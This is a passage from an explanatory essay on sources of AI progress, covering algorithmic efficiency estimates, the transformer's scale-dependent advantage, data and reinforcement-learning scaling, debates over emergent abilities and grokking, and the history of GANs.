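They also looked for a step change by letting the pace of algorithmic progress differ before and after a cut-off year. Progress looked much faster after a cut-off at the start of 2017, but only slightly faster after most of the other cut-offs they tried between 2016 and 2020. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

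The figure of 22,000 calls for some caution because the researchers never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Developers were adopting better algorithms and buying more compute in the same years, so it is hard to separate the two effects with a regression. The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one.

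### A few changes that pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by experiment. It measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach a given loss and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f.

The researchers began with ablations, which remove one component from a working system and measure how much worse it does. Using small transformers, they tested details of how the network processes numbers (activation functions, position encodings and normalisation) and how training updates it (learning-rate schedules and optimisers). Each gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch to transformers, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data,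 tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to only about 76-fold.

The missing part seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. After subtracting an estimated 1.9 for the loss that no model can remove, they found that the remaining loss was proportional to 1/C^0.067 for LSTMs and 1/C^0.093 for transformers, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore removes 14% of the remaining loss for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer. This small difference compounds as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, and the researchers extrapolate that the ratio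 was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Removing four later improvements from the transformer hardly changed its exponent.

The move from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's also matters more at scale, because a badly balanced model wastes more compute as the budget grows. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7-fold from the better balance, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

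Much of what looked like steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from steady spending on compute. If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2017 and never improved it, but kept buying more compute, its algorithm would still seem to get better every year when measured against an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models improves in compute efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

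This makes the transformer the best candidate so far for a step change in language modelling. It changed how quickly loss falls as compute increases, so the full benefit came only as developers' compute budgets grew. Its immediate advantage in 2017 was modest by AI Impacts' standard. A 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth in compute at four times a year, and Ho and colleagues' figure of 7.2 equals less than a year and a half. Neither the transformer nor any of the other changes counted here has anything to do with adversarial training.

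The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 compute budget. Varying the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves anchored to the loss measured at 10^16 operations. The two big changes account for most of the total throughout that range. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

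### Better data, and why the estimates disagree

Better training data is the other likely explanation for large efficiency gains. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he sees signs that real algorithmic advances have recently begun to contribute more.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. On ten fairly easy question-answering benchmarks, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12 times more compute, and the improvement in recipes to using 3.7 times more. Together they were equivalent to about 15 times more compute, well below the 44 times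 that multiplying the two gains would give.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think it mainly made enormous training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which they couldn't test with their small models. Small models may also gain more from carefully selected text than large ones do, because they have less room for anything else.

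Other estimates use measures closer to what people want from AI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability improves with compute alone, using three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family has four models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. They attributed the remaining improvement to better software, meaning algorithms and data together. Their estimate of software progress depends heavily on the choice of family, with a central figure of 4 times a year from LLaMA 2 and 20 times a year from LLaMA 3.1. They didn't have enough data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

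*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to METR's time horizons, so it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the literature and gives a best guess for all training.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
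| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Regression on text-prediction loss | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | Very sensitive to the slopes |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | METR time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Patel and Han | Small models, recipes and text together | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |
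| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. Gundlach and colleagues leave better data out of their total, Patel and Han leave out post-training and anything that helps only at large scale, and Epoch AI's guess includes everything. The rest comes from uncertainty, because developers often don't publish how much compute they used and few benchmarks stay informative for long. The 2024 regression also assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given date. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

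Epoch AI doubts that either scale or data alone explains the progress. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would have risen a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Scale-dependent improvements would account for part of this gain. But they can't easily explain why capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason for that.

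These studies agree that much of the progress in language modelling came from compute, and that little of the rest came from a long series of clever inventions. An exact percentage for the share due to brute-force scaling would be misleading, because the transformer's advantage depends on how much compute goes into it.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

All the scaling laws so far describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have put growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning to make reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the returns follow an S-curve:

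R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is that share at the start, and M is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a hypothetical model might start at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1. It would solve 24% of the problems with a tenth of C_mid, 40% with C_mid, 56% with ten times C_mid, and just under 60% with a hundred times C_mid.

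*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only at a late stage, far beyond most training runs on a limited budget, so few developers outside the largest companies reach the ceiling. Before that stage, a simpler formula in which the score rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute fits about as well as the formula with a ceiling, and both fit the measured range almost perfectly. Their forecasts are reliable up to about twice the measured compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. A developer can therefore plan the next doubling in mathematics with some confidence but has little idea where the ceiling is.

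A reasoning model also uses more compute every time it answers, because it writes out its intermediate steps. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute. Pretraining compute growing fourfold a year would take 1.7 years to increase that much. The gain came from a change of method, so it resembles a small level jump. Users pay for part of it, though, because each answer costs substantially more to produce. This kind of scaling is still brute force, but much of the cost comes after training.

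Reinforcement learning may also have temporarily sped up progress. When a method starts with a small share of a developer's compute, the developer can scale it up much faster than the total compute budget grows, but only until the method takes up most of that budget. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warns that progress may slow at that point.

### Whether returns are slowing

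In one sense, returns to compute have always been diminishing, as the scaling laws describe. Developers kept progress going by increasing compute exponentially. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years rather than 3.3.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected growth in compute to slow by around 2029, as investors reached their spending limits or chip factories ran out of capacity. It estimated that AI chips already used about 15% of that capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before new factories are needed. It also raised, but left open, the question of whether most of the returns from pretraining were already gone. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because the biggest algorithmic gains grow only when compute budgets do.

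Data could run short as well. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from more careful selection are limited. Text written by AI models might fill the gap. Patel and Han didn't test this, but they say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

A stronger version of the worry is that a lack of data would stop AI systems from speeding up AI research. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, concludes that data shortages would slow this acceleration but not prevent it. Patel and Han report a related argument from Ryan Greenblatt that much past progress on data came from testing which selections of text produced better models, and that automated researchers could do this too.

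The reply convincingly answers the claim that progress must stop once the supply of human text runs out. It is less convincing about a shortage of chips, because automated researchers would need compute to run their experiments, and some improvements look unimpressive until someone tries them at large scale. In either case, a slowdown might not be visible at once. Redwood Research expects AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does, so the effect of a 2029 slowdown in compute growth would appear in 2031 or 2032.

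## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Scaling laws predict a smooth fall in loss, yet some test scores stay at chance through several sizes of model and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. If these jumps are real, brute-force scaling can produce a step change without any change of method, but they are much weaker evidence of one if they result from how researchers score the tests.

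### Flat scores, then a rise

Many of the tasks use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives the model a few worked examples and then a new question, without further training. One task mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Small versions of GPT-3 score close to zero on it, and scores rise sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rise at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much training compute. Scores on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian follow the same pattern at around the same scale.

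MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with up to about 10 billion parameters do no better than that on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion do much better. On another test, Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters. It did not use the redesign suggested by GPT-3's developers, who had suspected that GPT-3's architecture was the cause of its poor score.

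Some prompting techniques also help only once a model is large enough. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought prompting, began to help only at about 100 billion parameters.

These curves have very few points. The GPT-3 family goes straight from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, a 14-fold increase in compute, and the Chinchilla family goes from 7 billion to 70 billion, a 66-fold increase. A score that climbed steadily across either gap would still look like a jump. The famous examples may also be unrepresentative. When Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, they found no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed jumps, and a relatively low share of arithmetic tasks showed them.

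### Marking the same answers differently

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suspected that the sudden jumps came from the way answers were scored. They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact string match, which gives one point for a perfect answer and zero otherwise, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size.

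Adding more test questions also showed that the small models scored above chance even with exact match. They succeeded too rarely for a short test to detect it.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the BIG-Bench cases that researchers had labelled as emergent. Over 92% of them used one of two metrics, exact string match or multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade gives full marks if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% takes the mark from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the truth, only moves from 0.26 to 0.24. When LaMDA's answers were rescored with the Brier score, its jumps disappeared. This is better evidence that the metric produced the jumps than the 92% figure, which would mean little if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway.

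The researchers also deliberately created jumps in image-recognition networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Small networks that read handwritten digits improved smoothly as they grew. But when the researchers gave a point only for reading every digit in a set correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the reported emergent abilities of language models may be artefacts, but they don't rule out that models can have such abilities. They add that with over 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families to search through, some combinations could appear to show jumps by chance.

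### How small gains add up over many steps

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The chance of getting the whole task right is then p multiplied by itself k times:

success = p^k

For a task of 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
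| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 70% to 80% barely changes the chance of getting every step right, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases that chance from 12% to 82%. A model with 70% accuracy per step would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The average number of errors, which is roughly what token edit distance measures, falls steadily as per-step accuracy rises.

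The same formula gives the length of task that a model completes half the time. Setting p^H = 0.5 and solving for H gives:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles H, so an improvement that looks trivial on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one. If the task must succeed nine times out of ten, the limit at 99% accuracy per step is only about 10 steps.

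"Mirage" is a slightly unfair word for this. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, so exact match may be the right metric for the person who has to pay it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute also depends on what a metric means for mastery of the task. A smooth rise in p can cross a real threshold without any jump in the underlying ability.

The formula also doesn't explain how quickly arithmetic scores rise with scale. The loss on a step is −ln p, so success rises from 10% to 90% only if that loss falls about 22-fold. If loss fell 3.4% with each doubling of compute, as Kaplan and colleagues measured on ordinary text, that would take nearly 90 doublings. The two largest versions of GPT-3 are fewer than four doublings apart, so for scores to rise that much between them, accuracy on each step of arithmetic must have improved far faster than text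 prediction in general.

Before Schaeffer's work, Wei and colleagues had raised the related objection that all-or-nothing marking doesn't explain why the intermediate steps get better. They measured loss on six emergent tasks and found that it fell even at model sizes where the score was flat, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at the size where the score began to rise sharply.

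### Testing the formula with running totals

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model repeats an easy step many times. Each model received a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

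The researchers tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the gains from size didn't seem to shrink, though no family had more than four sizes. Models that tie on a one-step test can therefore perform very differently on a long task, as the formula predicts.

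The formula assumes that accuracy per step is constant, but it fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that point, but larger size didn't protect models from the effect of earlier mistakes. One possible explanation is that models learned to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a long list of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

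Reasoning removed this effect, as Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at as few as four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. By the formula, those lengths correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so an extra 0.04 percentage points is enough to make the task length five times longer.

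Sinha and colleagues warn that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, which involves many more possible actions and may have several correct plans. In theory, a model could also add the numbers in parallel within a single turn, so the steps aren't strictly sequential.

### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work by Schaeffer and colleagues fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sudden appearance of abilities as contested.

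Wei and colleagues scored three tasks with written answers using several metrics that give partial credit, and performance jumped with scale under all of them. This does not rule out the metrics as the cause of the jump, because a metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues simulated one such metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, the score dropped sharply as the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

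*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence. The researchers trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and plotted the models' scores on 12 tests against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school maths problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

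Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards the level of pure guessing. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options 25% gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random gets 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest, for an average of 1.5. It can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less sure of its guesses.

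The same thing could make Schaeffer and colleagues' Brier curves look smoother than the underlying knowledge. Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities, and that the probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at the model size where scores rose.

Still, Du and colleagues found no sudden jump in scores. Scores begin to rise at the threshold and then climb gradually as loss falls, so what changes is the rate of improvement relative to loss. The team didn't test the maths problems with continuous metrics. Other developers also can't use a loss of 2.2 as a warning level, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

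### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling curves show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with 200 random seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples.

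At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped, but the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

Suppose successful training runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of runs that succeed at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. A developer who trains one model per size won't see those averages, because each model scores either 5% or 90%. She has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and the size at which it appears is partly luck.

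There was one real threshold. No run with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads (parallel units within a layer) learned to add longer numbers reliably, but at that minimum size a group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so testing one run per size would usually overestimate the threshold.

The two groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation.

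The researchers couldn't afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they took an already trained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and randomised its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mix. When 5% of the text was MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20%, they all scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently at 10%.

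Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so a score of 0% means the model failed to give valid answers, and much of this jump came from learning the format. It also happens before the jump that Wei and colleagues describe, which starts at 25%. But it shows how one basic skill can raise scores in dozens of subjects at once. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reports a similar but broader argument by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, many of the jumps on Wei and colleagues' list have the same few causes.

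### Sudden learning within one training run

A single model can also change abruptly as it trains. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly gets the new ones right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%.

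The fully trained network adds by turning, much as someone adds hours on a clock face. It represents each number as an angle, combines the two angles, and checks each possible answer by turning back by that amount to see whether it returns to the start. It does this at five different speeds, or frequencies, at once, and only the correct answer returns it to the start at all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies from the network's calculations, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

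Knowing the method, the researchers could measure how much of it the network had learned at earlier stages of training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and the loss with only those five taken out. Both changed continuously before the jump in accuracy. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the clock method alongside them. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, then removed what was left of the memorisation. Test accuracy rose sharply only in this last phase, after the network had learned the general method.

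*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism. Varma and colleagues used that account to predict that a network could lose the general method after learning it, and then confirmed the prediction. The review also notes that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Gradual progress inside a model therefore gives little warning if nobody yet knows what to look for. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) cites cases of grokking in deep networks other than transformers.

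*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that all-or-nothing scoring can't explain, because they appear even in continuous measures. Several statistics changed abruptly at the same time, including word length, vocabulary and KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The researchers take this as evidence of a genuine reorganisation. But word length and vocabulary are closely related, so one change could affect both, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

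### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if it learns every skill suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, called quanta. In this model, the network learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which they are needed follows a power law, so a few are needed constantly and a great many only rarely.

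Suppose the nth skill is needed in proportion to 1/n², and each use of a missing skill adds the same amount to the loss. After a network has learned the first 10 skills, about 5.8% of the original loss remains. After 100 skills, 0.6% remains, and after 1,000 skills, 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the remaining loss by about a factor of ten, which is a power law. The 100th skill accounts for only 0.006% of the original loss, so learning it would not noticeably change the loss curve, but the score on a test of that skill alone would jump from zero to full marks. Real language models improve much more slowly than in this example, so their rarer skills must account for a larger share of the loss.

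Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data. They also found tentative evidence that the frequencies of skills in large language models roughly follow a power law that matches the measured scaling. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that their model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, which takes into account how modern training methods speed up learning.

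If something like this is right, a jump in level on one narrow test is normal and tells us little about overall progress. The whole field would jump only if many skills appeared together, or if one appeared that many others depend on.

### What small models can show about large ones

Experiments on small models can show what is possible. Schaeffer and colleagues used image networks to show that the scoring method alone can create a jump. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size and showed that some jumps are real for a single model, even though the odds of a model succeeding change gradually with size. Nobody could afford such experiments on the largest models, since developers rarely train even two of them from scratch with the same settings.

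These experiments can't show how often abilities appear suddenly in frontier systems. The addition networks learned one narrow task, whereas a frontier model learns a huge number of skills from mixed text. Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its whole training set before it grokked, but Du and colleagues point out that large language models usually see too much text to memorise it all. A large model might still grok particular patterns, such as how to add numbers, while still far from learning the text as a whole.

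The large-model evidence in Wei and colleagues' survey, by contrast, comes from real systems, but it covers only a handful of sizes per family, typically with one run at each, and outsiders could rescore few of the answers. This evidence is not enough to distinguish a true threshold from a lucky run or a gap between the sizes tested.

### From model size to calendar time

Wei and colleagues plot all their curves against model size or compute, not date. OpenAI introduced the different sizes of GPT-3 together in 2020, so a jump between two of them is a difference between models of the same age and doesn't measure how fast AI was improving that year.

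Training compute is doubling every six months, so the 14-fold gap in the GPT-3 family represents about 1.9 years of growth, and the 66-fold gap in the Chinchilla family about three years. A score that jumps across either gap might have risen gradually over those years if developers had built models of the sizes in between.

The size at which an ability appears also changes over time. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better with about half of LaMDA's compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

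The p^k formula suggests that even very long tasks needn't become possible suddenly. For success to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step has to fall about 22-fold, or roughly four and a half halvings. This is true of almost any long task, whether 100 steps or 10,000. If errors halve every six months, the rise takes a little over two years. Success on a longer task starts to rise later, but no more steeply. It would jump within a few months only if errors fell much faster, as they can when developers change the method. DeepSeek, for example, went from failing at four steps to managing over 100 when it moved from direct answers to reasoning.

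## Gains from training against an opponent

Training against an opponent is another change of method that could make AI improve suddenly. GANs and self-play both produced famous results between 2014 and 2018, but it is hard to tell how much the opponent contributed, because the same projects also used more compute, better networks and, in games, a lot of search.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN by comparing it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The discriminator, D, receives a picture, x, and outputs the probability that it is real. One round of training goes like this:

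1. The generator makes a batch of fakes, and the program draws an equal batch of real pictures from the training set.
2. The discriminator rates both batches. Its parameters move a small step in the direction that raises its ratings of the real pictures and lowers its ratings of the fakes.
3. The generator makes a fresh batch of fakes, and the discriminator rates them.
4. Back-propagation carries the gradient through the discriminator into the generator, whose parameters move a small step in the direction that makes the fakes look more real to the discriminator.

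The generator never receives a real picture as input. Everything it learns about them comes through the discriminator's ratings. The two networks are playing for a single number, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

min over G, max over D: V = average of ln D(x) + average of ln(1 − D(G(z)))

If the discriminator rates every real picture 80% likely to be real and every fake 30%, V is ln 0.8 + ln 0.7, or −0.58. If it can no longer tell them apart and rates everything 50%, V is 2 × ln 0.5, or −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can push V below −1.39 against the best possible discriminator, and that only a perfect generator reaches that value. They also derived the ratings the best discriminator gives. If some kind of picture makes up 3% of the real ones and 1% of the fakes, it rates such pictures 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, likely to be real,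 so the generator can lower V by making more of them.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that this version of the game is mainly useful for theory. Early in training, the fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which leaves the generator almost no gradient to learn from. The 2014 paper addressed this by having the generator maximise ln D(G(z)) instead. For a fake that the discriminator rates 1% likely to be real, this makes the learning signal 99 times stronger. Researchers call a GAN trained this way a non-saturating GAN.

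The proof that training succeeds assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator becomes optimal after every change in the generator, but real training guarantees neither. If the generator trains too long without updating the discriminator enough, it can end up producing little besides a few pictures that always fool the discriminator. This is mode collapse, which Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario". For example, a generator that is supposed to draw all ten digits might draw only convincing 1s. Training can also be unstable, and the loss is a poor guide to what is going wrong, since the generator's loss can rise simply because the discriminator improved.

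### From small faces to StyleGAN

The first GAN performed about as well as the best of the earlier methods it was compared with. Each model was scored on an estimate of how probable it made real test pictures, with higher scores being better. On handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225 and the best rival 214. On small pictures of faces, the GAN scored 2,057 and the best rival 2,110, a gap within the margin of error. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their pictures were better than those of existing methods.

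Researchers later moved to the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and the spread of those numbers for real and generated pictures. With a single number per picture, it would be:

FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A lower FID is better. A generator that makes near-copies of one good picture can get the average right and still score badly because its pictures vary too little, so FID detects mode collapse. But it can't detect memorisation, since a program that stored the training pictures would score almost perfectly.

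Many variants of the GAN followed, most of them presented as improvements. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven, including both versions from 2014. They gave all seven essentially the same network design and tried 100 combinations of settings for each on each set of pictures. They then retrained the best combination 50 times from different random starting points. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. A supposedly worse variant could beat a better one if they tried more combinations of settings for it.

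| Average FID after tuning | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 objects | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN, 2014 | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| Variational autoencoder (no opponent) | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

The variants did slightly better than that summary implies. The Wasserstein GAN, which changes how the discriminator scores pictures, has a lower average distance than the 2014 version on all four sets, though on the digits and CIFAR-10 the gap is about the size of the scatter between runs. Compared with the original, the gradient penalty variant nearly halves the distance on faces but triples it on digits.

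The variational autoencoder in the last row, which learns to compress and rebuild pictures without an opponent, did worse than all seven GANs on all four datasets. This is one of the few comparisons of training with and without an adversary under similar conditions. The test is imperfect because Lucic and colleagues took their network design from an earlier GAN, and they warn that the methods might compare differently with larger networks.

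By the end of 2018, GANs could generate faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that looked like photographs. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) described the best known of these GANs, StyleGAN, and measured each change separately. On a new set of high-resolution faces, the earlier Progressive GAN scored 8.04, where lower is better. Longer training, tuned settings, smoother resizing and a different loss reduced the score to 5.25. Rebuilding the generator to control coarse features such as pose separately from fine ones such as hair reduced it to 4.40. So about 77% of the improvement came from changes made before the generator was rebuilt.

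Karras and colleagues did not change the discriminator throughout, and the loss that worked best on these faces was the non-saturating one from 2014 with an added penalty. The adversarial idea was a new method in 2014, but much of the later gain came from better generators, tuning and longer training. It is hard to say how large a jump the original idea was, because the 2014 scores use a different measure, and even the FIDs in the two studies are based on different pictures, resolutions and sample sizes. There is therefore no continuous record for counting years of progress.

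### What replaced GANs

Diffusion models have since taken over most general image generation. Developers add noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. The network doesn't have to be kept in balance with an opponent, so training is more stable and mode collapse is less of a problem. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that diffusion models had outperformed the best GANs at generating ImageNet pictures.

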